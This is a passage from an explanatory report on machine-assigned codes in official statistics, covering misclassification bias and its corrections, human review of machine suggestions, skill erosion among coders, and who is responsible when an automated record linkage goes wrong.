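= 0.02 × 0.95 + 0.98 × 0.05 = 0.068

In *Improving the output quality of official statistics based on machine learning algorithms*, Meertens, Diks and colleagues (2021) call the difference between the observed and true shares "misclassification bias" and say that statisticians commonly overlook it. The bias disappears only when the classifier wrongly includes as many records as it misses. If half of the reports described shocks, the same classifier would give a share of exactly 50 per cent.

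The errors also distort trends. If the true share doubled from 2 to 4 per cent, the observed share would rise only from 6.8 to 8.6 per cent, an increase of about a quarter.

### Recovering the true share

An agency that knows Se and Sp can turn the formula round:

p = (observed share − (1 − Sp)) / (Se + Sp − 1)

= (0.068 − 0.05) / 0.90 = 0.02

This corrects the total but doesn't show which 4,900 reports are wrong. It is also very sensitive to errors in Sp when the category is rare. The table shows what happens if the true share is 2 per cent and the agency believes both rates are 95 per cent.

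| Real Se | Real Sp | Observed share | Share after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 95% | 6.8% | 2.0% |
| 85% | 95% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| 95% | 97% | 4.8% | −0.2% |
| 95% | 93% | 8.8% | 4.2% |

A ten-point error in the assumed sensitivity hardly changes the estimated share, but a two-point error in the assumed specificity either doubles it or makes it negative. Statisticians usually replace a negative estimate with zero, but *Enhanced Inference for Finite Population Sampling-Based Prevalence Estimation with Misclassification Errors* (2023) found in simulations that this can slightly bias the estimates when the condition is rare and the sample is small.

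Measuring Sp to within one percentage point takes about 1,800 hand-checked non-cases. Even then, the result may not apply to new data. Beskorovainyi cites a test by Montbroussous and Monziols in which a price-coding model scored 97.4 per cent on labelled test data but coded only 41.4 per cent of spending correctly on new data from hard-discount shops. Part of that gap may arise because the second figure is weighted by spending, so one miscoded bestseller can lower it a lot.

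Meertens and colleagues compare this correction with another, called calibration, that starts from the classifier's answers. In the electric shock example, 28 per cent of the reports that the classifier selected and about 0.1 per cent of the rest describe real shocks. Applying those percentages to the two groups also gives 2 per cent. Calibration has a smaller expected error if the test records are a random sample of the records being counted.

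But agencies often keep using an old test set, because labelling a new one is expensive. If the true share has risen to 4 per cent since the old set was labelled, calibration gives only 2.5 per cent, and a larger test set from the same period would not help. The first correction still gives about 4 per cent, provided that Se and Sp have not changed. That assumption is reasonable for electric shocks if employers describe them in the same words every year, but it would have been a bad one for respiratory illnesses in 2020.

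### When errors differ between groups

Suppose two regions both have a true share of 2 per cent, but Sp is 97 per cent in the first and 93 per cent in the second, perhaps because employers in the second write less clearly. The agency will report 4.8 per cent for the first region and 8.8 per cent for the second. If it corrects both figures with the average Sp, it gets −0.2 and 4.2 per cent. Either way, a researcher comparing the regions will find a difference that does not exist.

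Yang and Wang (2026), in *Benchmark Illusion*, simulated this problem with 10,000 patients, half of whom took a new drug. The drug increased the risk of a side effect by 1.0 on the log-odds scale, which statisticians often use for yes-or-no outcomes. Three simulated annotators then recorded which patients had the side effect.

| Annotator's errors | Accuracy | Estimated effect (true effect 1.0) |
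|---|---|---|
| Random | 85.0% | 0.62 |
| Misses 25% of cases on the new drug, 1% of the others | 93.6% | 0.37 |
| Misses 3% of cases on the new drug, 30% of the others | 93.8% | 1.43 |

The least accurate annotator gave the best estimate. The other two were almost equally accurate, but one made the drug look much safer than it was and the other made it look more dangerous.

*Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) says that an LLM with 95 per cent accuracy can cause arbitrary bias. That is too strong for a simple total, since errors in 5 per cent of records can move an overall share by at most five percentage points, although this is a large error when the true share is 2 per cent.

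Yang and Wang also repeated two published studies, replacing the human labels with those of different LLMs. In a trial of a reading programme, human graders' essay scores gave an effect of 0.44. Scores from eight LLMs gave effects between 0.19 and 0.35, and the LLM that agreed best with the human graders did not give the effect closest to 0.44. In a study of Russian state television, labels from some models supported the original finding that the news tended to credit officials with good economic news. Labels from other models suggested that the news tended to blame officials for bad news.

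### How often LLM labels lead to wrong conclusions

In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) studied this on a much larger scale. They took 37 labelling tasks from published social science, such as deciding whether a sentence in a party manifesto is economically left-wing or right-wing, and had 18 LLMs produce 13 million labels. They then tested 2,361 hypotheses about differences between groups, for example that Conservative manifestos contain more right-wing sentences than Labour ones.

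They tested each hypothesis once with human labels and once with LLM labels. They counted the result from the LLM labels as wrong if it showed a statistically significant difference where the human labels showed none, missed one that the human labels showed, or reversed its direction.

The best models led to wrong conclusions about 31 per cent of the time and the smallest about 50 per cent, while random labels would have done so 53 per cent of the time. The 31 per cent figure is an average of two error rates. With GPT-4o, the best model, 26 per cent of the hypotheses with no real difference produced a false positive. Where there was a real difference, GPT-4o's labels missed it 32 per cent of the time and reversed it 4 per cent of the time.

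High F1 scores made wrong conclusions less likely but did not rule them out. In one task, some combinations of model and prompt had an F1 of 0.93 and still led to wrong conclusions half the time. Wrong conclusions were no less likely on tasks where people agreed with each other. A dishonest researcher could also try several models and prompts and keep the result they wanted. For 94 per cent of the hypotheses with no real difference, at least one combination produced a statistically significant difference.

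Baumann and colleagues count a conclusion as wrong even when the result from human labels is barely significant and a nearly identical result from LLM labels falls just short of significance. Errors were most common in such borderline cases, but they were still frequent in clear ones.

Today's models are much better than GPT-4o, so error rates are probably lower now. But higher accuracy alone is unlikely to solve the problem, because the remaining errors can still fall more heavily on one group. *Misclassification in Automated Content Analysis Causes Bias in Regression* (TeBlunthuis, Hase and Chan, 2023) reviewed communication studies that used machine classifiers and found that most ignored the bias that misclassification causes.

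### Correcting machine labels with a small human sample

An agency can correct a total based on machine labels by having people label a small random sample of the records. Suppose clerks code 1,000 of the injury reports by hand. On average, they will find 20 electric shocks, while the machine will have reported 68 in the same reports. The machine's share is therefore 4.8 percentage points too high in the sample, and subtracting this from its overall figure of 6.8 per cent gives 2 per cent.

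This is a simple case of prediction-powered inference. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) gives the general formula:

estimate = λ × (average machine label in the unchecked records) + average of (human label − λ × machine label) in the sample

λ sets how much weight the machine's labels get. With λ = 1, the formula gives the simple correction above, and with λ = 0 it uses only the human labels. For any fixed λ, the estimate is right on average no matter how biased the machine is, because the formula adds the bias once and subtracts it once. The choice of λ affects only the margin of error.

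In the shock example, the human labels alone give a margin of error of about 0.87 percentage points. Setting λ to 1 raises it to 1.35 points because the machine's many false alarms add noise. The best value of λ, about 0.28, lowers it to 0.75 points.

That is a small improvement for a machine with 95 per cent accuracy. By a rule of thumb in *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026), the number of human labels needed falls by about R² × 100 per cent, where R² is the squared correlation between the human and machine labels. Here R² is only 0.25, so the agency saves about a quarter of the hand coding. If half the reports described shocks, the same error rates would give an R² of 0.81 and save about four fifths. Keeping the model's probabilities instead of only its top answer can save more, according to *Beyond Hard Labels* (2026).

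Design-based supervised learning applies a similar correction to each record, so that researchers can use the labels in further analysis. The method starts with the record's machine label. If a person has also checked the record, it adds the difference between the human and machine labels, divided by the record's chance of being checked. If clerks check one record in 50, each difference they find counts 50 times, to represent similar errors in the unchecked records.

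Both methods depend on how the institution chooses which records to check. Prediction-powered inference in its basic form needs the checked and unchecked records to come from the same population. *Industrializing Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) warns that the method's usual margins of error become less reliable in small samples. Design-based supervised learning lets people check difficult records more often, but every record must have a known, nonzero chance of being selected.

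The Bureau of Labor Statistics' ordinary hand coding would not meet this condition. People code only the reports on which the model is unsure, so their codes cannot show how often the model is wrong when it is confident. In *Autocoding the Survey of Occupational Injuries and Illnesses*, Measure recommended holding back a sample of cases to keep reassessing the system. If that sample is random, it can also supply the labels for a correction.

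The methods also treat the human labels as correct, even when pairs of injury-coding experts agree only 70 per cent of the time. A correction therefore moves the total towards what people would have reported, including any mistakes they tend to share.

Baumann and colleagues found that simply mixing some human labels in with the LLM's left the false-positive rate at 30 to 38 per cent. One correction, which has people check the records where the LLM seems most likely to be wrong, brought the rate down to the usual 5 per cent with only 100 human labels. But the corrections also made the analysis miss more real differences, raising the share missed by up to 60 percentage points. On average, researchers did best by collecting 1,000 human labels and ignoring the LLM, although even then about 20 per cent of conclusions were wrong. The shock example shows how ignoring a machine's labels can be better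 than giving them full weight.

### When a pipeline learns from its own output

All these corrections need new human labels, and automation reduces the supply, as it has at the German National Library and in the US injury survey. The new labels may also be unrepresentative. At the National Library of Medicine, according to Giustini and colleagues, curators concentrate on high-impact subjects and topics that people often search for.

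An institution that needs more training data may be tempted to use the machine's own labels. Suppose human coders put 70 per cent of "firefighter/paramedic" reports under firefighters and 30 per cent under paramedics. A model that always picks the most probable code will put all of them under firefighters. The next model, if trained on those codes, will learn that such workers are never paramedics.

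*Data Feedback Loops* (2022) tested this kind of retraining on images and text and found that it could make a model more useful while amplifying its biases. The bias was more stable when the model's outputs kept the proportions of its training data. A model that chose codes at random according to their probabilities would keep those proportions, so in the example 30 per cent of the reports would still go to paramedics. But it would match the human code only 58 per cent of the time, compared with 70 per cent if it always chose firefighter. An institution can avoid this trade-off by publishing the most probable code, calculating totals from the probabilities and keeping machine-assigned codes out of the training data.

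*A Mathematical Model of the Hidden Feedback Loop Effect* (2024) cites similar loops in other fields: a predictive policing system that biased its own predictions by changing the incident data, and a healthcare system whose earlier errors made its later predictions worse.

MEDLINE lacks human examples for new headings. This is a documented case of the shrinking supply of such examples, but it doesn't show that MEDLINE's accuracy has fallen. In 2024, the National Library of Medicine planned to experiment with ways to generate the missing examples, possibly with help from other AI. A mistake in those examples could spread to later articles on the same topic unless a curator noticed it.

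## What happens when people check the machine's work

A common safeguard is to have a person check a pipeline's output before anyone uses it. A hand coder given the report about the janitor on the wet gym floor has to read it, decide what happened and find the code, while a reviewer sees the same report with the code for a fall already filled in and only has to decide whether to keep it.

### Accepting, changing and overlooking

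Survey organisations met this problem long before they used machine learning, because they often had a second coder check the first coder's work. The second coder can see the first one's code in dependent verification, but works only from the original answer in independent verification. Lyberg, Eckman and colleagues (2012) report in *Cognitive aspects of dependent verification in survey operations* that coders who could see the first code missed at least half of the errors. Independent checks find more errors, but they cost more and are harder to run, and the second coder makes mistakes too.

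Reviewers make errors of acceptance, when they leave a wrong code in place, and errors of omission, when they fail to add something the machine left out. They also overcorrect by changing codes that were right.

Omissions are a particular danger in subject indexing. Suppose MEDLINE's network gives an article five correct headings but leaves off the one for newborns. A curator who checks only those five will find nothing to change. To notice the gap, she must read the abstract and ask what else the article is about, which is most of the work of indexing it. Some omissions are easier to catch. When Lyberg and colleagues had people check lists of homes for a survey, the checkers added 81 per cent of the missing homes, presumably because they could see them in the street.

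Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when other evidence shows it is wrong. Anchoring is the pull of the first answer a person sees, which can affect even people who reject that answer. For example, a coder might see that the suggested code for a broken wrist is wrong and pick the code next to it without rechecking the full list. Some people have the opposite tendency to automation bias, called algorithm aversion, and stop trusting a system after seeing it make a mistake, even if it makes fewer mistakes than they do.

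*Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) takes four explanations for poor checking from older survey research. People try to save effort, and they use mental shortcuts instead of weighing each case. They go easy on a source they like or consider competent. They also expect a system to follow some logic, so they give an odd answer the benefit of the doubt.

These habits affect the kind of error that remains as well as the number. Beck and colleagues cite an earlier finding that people who correct a machine's suggestions leave more systematic errors, while people who work without suggestions make more random ones. Systematic errors are more dangerous for a researcher comparing two regions or two drugs. They are also harder to detect by comparing reviewers, since two people may agree because they saw the same wrong suggestion.

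### An experiment with 2,784 reviewers

Beck and colleagues ran one of the largest experiments on this kind of work. They recruited 2,784 people in the United States through an online platform and showed each of them ten tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports. Above each table was a figure for a particular year and type of emission, "according to the AI", and the participant had to say whether it was correct. The researchers had written the suggestions themselves, which let them control where the errors fell, and had copied the sorts of mistakes that LLMs had made on the same task.

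They varied three things at random:

- **Effort:** half of the participants had to type in the right figure whenever they rejected a suggestion, and the others only had to reject it.
- **First impressions:** the first three suggestions were either all right or all wrong.
- **Pay:** half could earn a bonus of £0.75 if they finished among the most accurate 10 per cent.

The researchers then measured performance on the other seven tables, four of which came with a wrong suggestion. People caught some kinds of errors much more often than others.

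| Error in the suggested figure | Caught by participants |
|---|---|
| Wrong digits | 82% |
| Right table, but wrong year or type of emission | about 77% |
| Figure did not meet the rules for what counts | 31% |

Participants accepted more than two thirds of the suggestions that broke the rules, even though the rules were on every screen. One rule, for instance, required a figure to cover the whole company, not just its factories in one country. Only 21 per cent accepted a correct suggestion for another table, where people needed to know about two ways of counting emissions from purchased electricity to see that it was right.

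This is discouraging for anyone who relies on review to supply professional judgement. A short program could catch many of the wrong digits by checking whether the suggested number appears in the table. Institutions want people to apply rules to particular cases, and the participants did worst at that. Trained staff would probably do better, since the participants were not emissions specialists. But a cataloguer also applies a rule when deciding whether a topic fills 20 per cent of a book, and a wrong heading can look as plausible as a wrong emissions figure.

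Participants who had to type in the right figure rejected fewer suggestions. They accepted more wrong ones but overcorrected less, so their accuracy was no worse (68 per cent, compared with 66 per cent for the others). Neither the first three suggestions nor the bonus made a meaningful difference. Beck and colleagues suggest that an institution worried about the effect of extra effort could have one group flag errors and another fix them.

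Participants' opinion of AI was the strongest predictor of their performance. About 1,230 of them had answered a survey about their views a week earlier. Those with a low opinion of AI and automation were more accurate, mainly because they let fewer errors through, though they also rejected more correct suggestions.

These results do not show that institutions should hire sceptics, because suspicion was an advantage in this experiment. Four of the seven suggestions were wrong, so a participant who rejected all of them without reading them would have scored 57 per cent, not far below the actual average. In a pipeline that is right 95 per cent of the time, a suspicious reviewer has many more chances to spoil a good record than to fix a bad one.

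The experiment also had no group that worked without suggestions, so it cannot show whether the suggestions caused people to misapply the rules or they would have done so anyway.

### The Bureau of Labor Statistics' plan to test suggested codes

*Note to Reviewer* (Kaplan, 2021) describes a US Bureau of Labor Statistics plan for a study of 1,260 online workers with good records on categorising tasks. Each would read 24 fictional injury reports and choose the injured person's job title from a list of ten. Sixty participants would see no suggestions, and the rest would see three suggested titles for each report.

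The Bureau wanted to know which ways of presenting a suggestion make people accept it uncritically. Some participants would hear that the program was highly accurate, and others that it was still in testing and might make mistakes. Some would see a probability beside each suggestion, some a ranking and some neither. In half the cases, the labels would be misleading. For example, the title "firefighter" might get a low probability for someone whose job is to put out fires.

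The Bureau does not seem to have published any results, so the effect of suggested codes on injury coding is still an open question. Even good results would have needed a follow-up with real coders. The Bureau had too few of them for an experiment of this size and feared that a bad first experience would permanently discourage them from using suggestions.

One part of the design is still useful. Half of the participants with suggestions would see them only after choosing a title, and could then change their choice. A coder who chooses first cannot anchor on the machine's answer. The Bureau's own system was similar at first, since according to Oh it was used only for review and did not assign codes. The drawback is that people still have to do all the coding, which defeats the main purpose of automating it.

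### What a correction costs

As a hypothetical example, suppose a pipeline codes 10,000 records and gets 5 per cent of them wrong. A reviewer spends 30 seconds on each record and catches 60 per cent of the errors. The review takes about 83 hours and corrects 300 records, leaving 200 wrong. That is about 17 minutes of review for each correction.

The checking may be worth the time, since coding 10,000 injury reports from scratch would take about 833 hours at the Bureau's estimate of five minutes each. Seventeen minutes is very little time to spend keeping one woman's allergies out of another's chart, but it's a lot for a marginal subject heading.

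Each correction takes more review time as the pipeline improves. If only 1 per cent of the records were wrong, the same 83 hours would produce 60 corrections, or one every 83 minutes. The reviewer would also see 99 good records for every bad one, which would make it hard to stay alert.

The example so far assumes that the reviewer never changes a correct record. If she wrongly changes just 2 per cent of the 9,500 correct ones, she creates 190 new errors, and the 83 hours of review reduce the total by only 110. At a little over 3 per cent, the new errors cancel out the corrections. In Beck and colleagues' study, the extra effort of typing in the right answer led people to correct fewer errors, but it also prevented needless changes. In a mostly accurate pipeline, the second effect could easily be larger.

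### Checking only the doubtful records

Most institutions lack the resources to review every record, so they send people the ones with low confidence scores. In *Autocoding open ended text into item codes in the CE Diary Survey*, Pollock describes such a system for a survey in which households write down what they buy. A dictionary of known entries codes about half of the records. A machine-learning model handles others, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics expects to flag 10 to 20 per cent of one group of entries for human review.

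In the invented example, suppose the 1,500 records with the lowest scores contain 300 of the 500 errors. The reviewer could check these records at the usual speed, or spend two minutes coding each one without seeing the machine's suggestion. Suppose the second method catches 85 per cent of the errors.

| Method | Hours | Errors corrected | Errors left | Minutes per correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
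| Review all 10,000 records | 83 | 300 | 200 | 17 |
| Review the 1,500 doubtful ones | 12.5 | 180 | 320 | 4 |
| Code the 1,500 doubtful ones afresh | 50 | 255 | 245 | 12 |

Reviewing only the doubtful records takes 15 per cent of the time needed for a full review and yields 60 per cent of the corrections. Checking the other 8,500 would add 120 corrections, at about 35 minutes each. If the reviewer again spoils 2 per cent of the correct records she sees, the smaller review also removes more errors overall, a net 156 compared with 110 for the full review. People may make more needless changes to doubtful records, but the smaller review would still remove more errors until they spoiled about 6 per cent of the correct records among them.

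An institution also has to decide how much of a doubtful record to review. The US Census Bureau's earlier occupation and industry coder used a cut-off of 88 per cent, according to slides published by the National Academies. If either code scored below that, both went to a clerk. This takes longer than checking one code, but each code can help the clerk check the other.

The weakness of this approach is that nobody reviews the errors the model is confident about. The example has 200 of them, and a more careful reviewer would not reduce that number. Most of Qwen2.5-32B's false matches between French suppliers would also go unreviewed. Matching records that blocking kept apart are never scored, so nobody would review them either.

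In Lin and Yeh's system for systematic reviews, an LLM attaches a confidence score to each piece of data it extracts from a study, and a person reviews the flagged items. Lin and Yeh acknowledge that nobody has calibrated these scores, so a high score may not mean a low risk of error. For screening, the LLM reads each title and abstract twice, and people resolve the disagreements. If it wrongly rejects a study both times, the study is excluded without human review. Lin and Yeh say that the two readings measure the model's stability and cannot replace two independent reviewers.

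### Losing the skill to check

A reviewer needs to know the work well enough to recognise a mistake, and people learn that mostly by doing the work. *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2023) examines what happens when they stop. Accountants at one firm had for years relied on software to handle fixed assets, such as buildings and machines that lose value over time. When the firm stopped using the software, it became clear that they no longer understood the task well enough to do it themselves, although they had remained accountable for the results.

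In the study, as the accountants relied more on the software, they and their managers became complacent. They paid less attention to what it was doing, made less effort to keep up their own knowledge and checked its results less carefully. Their skill declined, which made them rely on the software even more. Because the software kept working, neither the staff nor the managers noticed the decline.

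Evidence from a single firm doesn't establish how common this is, and losing a skill is often harmless. Few accountants need to do long division. The loss becomes a problem when an institution relies on people to catch a system's errors or take over from it. The Bureau of Labor Statistics relied on people in this way when Covid arrived, and it still had coders who knew how to do the job.

New staff may never acquire the skill. At the investment bank Anthony observed, junior bankers who ran the software without interpreting its results developed less expertise. An injury coder who starts today gets mainly the reports for which the model's confidence was low. She may become good at hard cases, but sees few of the ordinary ones that would teach her what a normal report looks like.

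Cataloguers have a similar reason to object to becoming verifiers. When the headings are already there, a cataloguer may be tempted to skip working out what the book is about and check only whether each heading seems reasonable. A library that has its cataloguers verify headings instead of assigning them may therefore end up with staff who are worse at catching errors.

The work may also become duller. Beck and colleagues cite research in which people performed better while working with AI, but the experience left them less motivated and more bored when they went back to working alone.

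An institution can slow the loss by having staff code some records from scratch. This takes time, but the resulting codes can also be used as new training data and to check the pipeline. A later section covers how to choose these records.

### Does a human check improve the result?

A check can help only if the reviewer is right when she overrules the machine. Suppose a model is right 80 per cent of the time and a reviewer working alone would be right 60 per cent of the time. If she replaces the model's answer whenever she disagrees with it, the institution pays for a review that lowers accuracy from 80 to 60 per cent.

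People who check a model's work may be less accurate than the model. Rossow et al. (2025) had LLMs and human enumerators assign occupation and industry codes to answers from Zambia's Labour Force Survey, and every LLM they tested was significantly more accurate than the enumerators. Specialist coders might have done better, but even experts and several rounds of checking don't guarantee more accurate codes than a model's. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' manual process included a regional reviewer, a national reviewer and automatic rules for catching errors. According to Measure, an early version of the model working alone still beat that process by six percentage points on occupation codes.

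People may also struggle with the same records as the machine. He and Schonlau (2021), in *Coding Text Answers to Open-ended Questions*, estimated how likely human coders and statistical models were to miscode each answer. The models made more mistakes than the people, but the likelihood of a mistake was about as closely correlated between a model and a person as between two people. A reviewer may still notice a problem, since she and the model won't necessarily choose the same wrong code, but she is likely to be least reliable on the answers the model is most likely to miscode.

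Adding a second machine may not solve this. He and Schonlau found that two very different models made such similar errors that a second automated coder would be redundant. Those were older statistical models, and institutions are now trying the idea with LLMs. Yan (2026) reports in *Leveraging Artificial Intelligence to Code “Other/Specify” Responses in Surveys* that NORC, a US research organisation, is considering having several language models vote on a code, among other options. The German National Library got better subject terms by combining models, so whether a second model helps probably depends on how different the models' mistakes are.

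Human checks work in some settings. Participants in Beck and colleagues' experiment caught most of the slips they could verify by looking at the table. People can also raise accuracy when an institution gives them the right records. Measure describes how to choose a confidence threshold for injury codes. The institution tries every possible value, using the model's code above it and the human code below it, and compares the combined results with a gold standard. It keeps the threshold that gives the best overall quality. People then code the records at confidence levels where the test has shown that they improve the data.

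The case for a human check is strongest when the person can get evidence that the machine did not have. Rossow and colleagues attribute most of the LLMs' remaining errors to incomplete job descriptions or mistakes in the reference codes. Rereading an incomplete description will not supply the missing details, but Kaplan notes that injury coders often telephone employers to ask for more. HMRC's payroll check worked because staff had evidence separate from the travel records.

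The most direct challenge to mandatory checks comes from systematic reviewing. Lin and Yeh describe otto-SR, a rival LLM system built for full automation, which reproduced 12 reviews from Cochrane, a leading publisher of health care reviews. It found 96.7 per cent of the eligible studies in screening and extracted data with 93.1 per cent accuracy. Lin and Yeh accept that these results suggest full automation can outperform people on individual tasks, but caution that the evaluation used an LLM as the judge.

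Their own system nevertheless keeps its five human decisions. They defend these as a way to build trust when a review addresses a new question and there is no earlier answer to compare with, but they do not claim that the decisions have been proven to improve quality. This defence is candid but uncomfortable, because if a check does not make the results more accurate, readers are wrong to trust them more because of it. The check may mainly provide someone to blame, a possibility discussed in the next section.

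Even where a pipeline is more accurate than people, somebody still has to read some records to notice things like a new illness. That is a better reason to have a few alert people read a varied selection of records than to have one tired person approve all of them.

An institution can test on its own records whether a mandatory check improves accuracy. It needs to compare three sets of codes with a gold standard: the pipeline's codes, the same codes after review, and codes from people who never saw the pipeline's suggestions. Without the third set, it cannot tell whether reviewers who miss an error lack the knowledge to spot it or would have coded the record correctly without the pipeline's suggestion.

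## Arguments about who is responsible for an error

An invented case helps to compare the main arguments. A health service wants to know how often patients return to hospital within 30 days of a certain operation. A linkage unit uses a supplier's model to join the operation records to later admissions. Ann Carter had the operation at a small hospital and recovered well. A different Ann Carter, born on the same day but living in another town, went into hospital with pneumonia two weeks after that operation. The model gives the pair a score of 0.97, above the unit's threshold of 0.90, so the unit links the two women's records as if they belonged to one patient.

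The unit delivers the file, without names, to an analyst who publishes a readmission rate for each hospital. The small hospital did 20 of these operations and one patient was actually readmitted, a rate of 5 per cent, but the false link raises the published rate to 10 per cent. The health service stops the operations there for three months while it investigates, so patients on the waiting list wait longer.

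The file contained 600,000 links, and checking them all at one minute each would have taken 10,000 hours. The unit's clerks used to check only the 6,000 links in which the names and birth dates matched but the addresses did not, which took 100 hours. To save money, the unit's manager had told them to check only a random tenth of these, which did not include the two Ann Carters.

### Five meanings of "responsible"

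People who ask who was responsible for the wrong rate could be asking at least five different questions.

| Meaning | In the linkage case |
|---|---|
| Causing the error | The supplier, the unit, the manager and the analyst all contributed |
| Having a duty to prevent it | The supplier should test its model, the unit should check its links, the manager should pay for enough checking and the analyst should query surprising rates |
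| Owing an explanation | The hospital can ask the unit why it joined the records and the analyst why she published the rate |
| Deserving blame | This depends on what each person controlled and knew |
| Owing compensation | An organisation might owe the hospital money even if none of its staff did anything wrong |

A person can be responsible in one sense but not in another. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025), a handbook chapter, gives the example of a scientist who gets a fly in her eye, stumbles and breaks a tube of poison, killing her colleagues. She caused the deaths but does not deserve blame for them, though she would if she had dropped the tube on purpose. She also had a duty to check her tubes for cracks, whether or not one ever broke.

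A person is usually to blame for an error only if she had both control and knowledge. She had control if she could have acted differently and doing so would have made a difference. The manager, for example, controlled the budget for checking, while the analyst controlled only what she published. A person had knowledge if she knew the relevant facts or should have known them.

Opacity mainly weakens the knowledge condition. Nobody at the unit could have predicted that the model would give this pair 0.97, and the analyst never saw the names. But everyone there knew that some links would be false. Much of the disagreement is about whether such general knowledge is enough for blame.

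### The responsibility gap

Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, argues that learning machines can cause harm for which nobody is responsible. With an ordinary machine, the operator is responsible if it works as the manual describes, and the manufacturer is responsible if it does not. The operator has control because she can learn from the manual what the machine will do.

A manual cannot specify in advance how a machine that learns will behave. Matthias imagines a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office tower and one day leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, making him miss an important meeting. Neither the manufacturer nor the operator could have predicted this, because the lift had changed its own settings since leaving the factory. Matthias concludes that society must either stop using such machines, which he considers unrealistic, or face a responsibility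 gap.

In the linkage case, the supplier could say that its model worked as intended, since no linkage model is perfect. The unit could say that it could not have foreseen this particular mistake. If both are right, nobody seems to deserve blame for the false link.

But the unit did not need to foresee this particular mistake. It knew that people with the same name and birth date are easy to confuse, and it had a list of 6,000 links to look at. Matthias rejects this kind of reasoning in a note about lifts. He says that a statistic about how lifts usually perform does not guarantee against errors, and so does not help settle who is responsible. That seems too strict, because a driver who speeds past a school is to blame for hitting a child even without knowing which child would run into the road.

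Matthias also rejects human checking as a solution, because nobody would need the machine if an expert could verify everything it did. He adds that supervision can be impossible for economic reasons. That applies to checking 600,000 links, but the manager had only 6,000. The manager saved 90 hours by not checking them all, and calling the full check impossible would hide the decision that it wasn't worth the time.

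The argument is also weaker for a model that stays the same between updates, as many linkage models do. Unlike the lift, such a model can be tested before anyone uses it, for instance on pairs of people who share a name and a birth date.

A smaller responsibility gap remains. Suppose the supplier had tested the model properly, the clerks had checked all 6,000 links, and the false link had come from a pair that nobody had reason to doubt. Then nobody would deserve blame. This also happens without learning machines, as in Matthias's example of a technician who loses a remote-controlled vehicle on Mars in a sandstorm. He notes that society often spreads the cost of such accidents through taxes and insurance.

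### Choosing a tool that nobody can inspect

Another reply to Matthias is that the blame lies in an earlier choice. A drunk driver may be unable to control the car at the moment of the crash, but is to blame for having driven drunk. Similarly, an institution that chooses a model it cannot inspect is responsible for its own ignorance and cannot use that ignorance as an excuse.

Taken literally, this would rule out much ordinary specialised work, since doctors rely on laboratory equipment they could not take apart. Durán's argument that a good track record can justify trust suggests a better version, in which the fault lies in relying on a model without enough evidence that it works. If the linkage unit read the supplier's average accuracy and never tested the model on people with the same name and birth date, it was at fault long before the case of the two Ann Carters arose.

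Staff can answer that they had no choice. The analyst did not pick the model and may have no other source of linked data. She is therefore not to blame for the choice of model, but she could still have questioned a rate based on two patients, or refused to publish rates for hospitals with so few operations. The linkage unit may not have had a choice either, if a central purchasing office signed the contract. In that case, the blame moves to whoever in that office made the choice.

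Some organisations do have alternatives to other firms' models, but using them can mean limiting their products. For *Machine Learning Practices Outside Big Tech*, Hopkins and Booth (2021) interviewed 17 people, most from start-ups and small companies. The head of analytics at a property company had stopped using other firms' proprietary models because they were hard to inspect when something went wrong. Two language-learning start-ups were building their own models because they could not afford Google's translation service, and both had limited what their products did.

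People can also learn to rely less blindly on a model. In 2019, fourteen Dutch healthcare professionals took a four-month course in machine learning and built prediction models for their own organisations. They kept asking for general rules, such as how strict to be about leaving out variables, but the teacher could rarely give any. On the last day, one admitted to running scripts and often having no idea what they compared. The participants dealt with this uncertainty largely by asking psychiatrists and other colleagues what the data meant and which errors mattered. They also preferred a model they could explain to one that predicted slightly better.

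That describes responsible reliance well, but such reliance requires time and people to ask. The participants had a teacher and their employers' backing, whereas the analyst in the linkage case has a file without names and perhaps a deadline.

### The problem of many hands

When several people are at fault, it can be hard to say who is at fault for what. The political theorist Dennis Thompson described this "problem of many hands" among public officials in 1980, and the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum applied it to computer systems in 1996. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022), which Nissenbaum co-wrote, revisits her analysis for machine learning.

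The handbook chapter distinguishes the problem of dividing responsibility among several people from a responsibility gap, in which nobody is responsible. Its example is the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise*, which capsized off Belgium in 1987 and killed nearly 200 people. A crew member had gone to sleep and left the doors open, somebody else had failed to check them, and the ship was unstable to begin with. Several people were responsible, but it was difficult to work out how much responsibility each of them had.

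On this view, a good investigator is more useful in the linkage case than a new theory. Suppose a clerk who checks a false link notices the mistake 60 per cent of the time. The chance of catching the false link between the two Ann Carters then fell from 60 per cent before the cut to 6 per cent after it. The investigator can work this out without knowing anything about the model's internals.

However, a group can leave a gap in responsibility even when an investigator knows everything. Suppose a panel of three had to review the analyst's rates and would publish them only if a majority answered yes to each of two questions.

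| Panel member | Are the links accurate enough? | Is the analysis sound? | Should the rates appear? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| B | Yes | No | No |
| C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The panel publishes the rates, although two of its three members, B and C, think it should not. If the rates turn out to be wrong, B and C can say they opposed publication, and A can say the decision was not A's alone.

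*Higher-Order Responsibility* (2025) discusses a proof by Braham and van Hees that a procedure like this one can avoid both responsibility gaps and the fragmentation of responsibility only if a single person dictates the result. The procedure involves no machine, so an institution that got rid of its opaque models could still have such gaps.

A milder remedy than dictatorship is to name one official who must answer for the result, even if other people make some of the decisions. HMRC had nobody in this position when it suspended child benefit payments. But such an official can do little about decisions made inside an outside company.

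### Responsibility along the supply chain

In *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains*, Cobbe, Veale and Singh (2023) argue that the many hands increasingly belong to separate companies. The supplier in the linkage case might have adapted another company's language model, rented computers from a third and paid a fourth to label training pairs. Each company can usually see the ones it deals with directly, and perhaps the next ones along, but little beyond that. Cobbe and colleagues call this limit the accountability horizon.

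The supplier may not know that the unit will use the links to calculate rates for hospitals with only 20 operations, where one false link can double the rate. The unit may not know whether the model's training data included different people with the same name and birth date. Cobbe and colleagues conclude that, in many cases, nobody knows enough about both how a system was made and how it is used to assess its risks reliably. A supplier could avoid some of this ignorance by asking its customers what they use the links for, much as banks have to ask about their clients.

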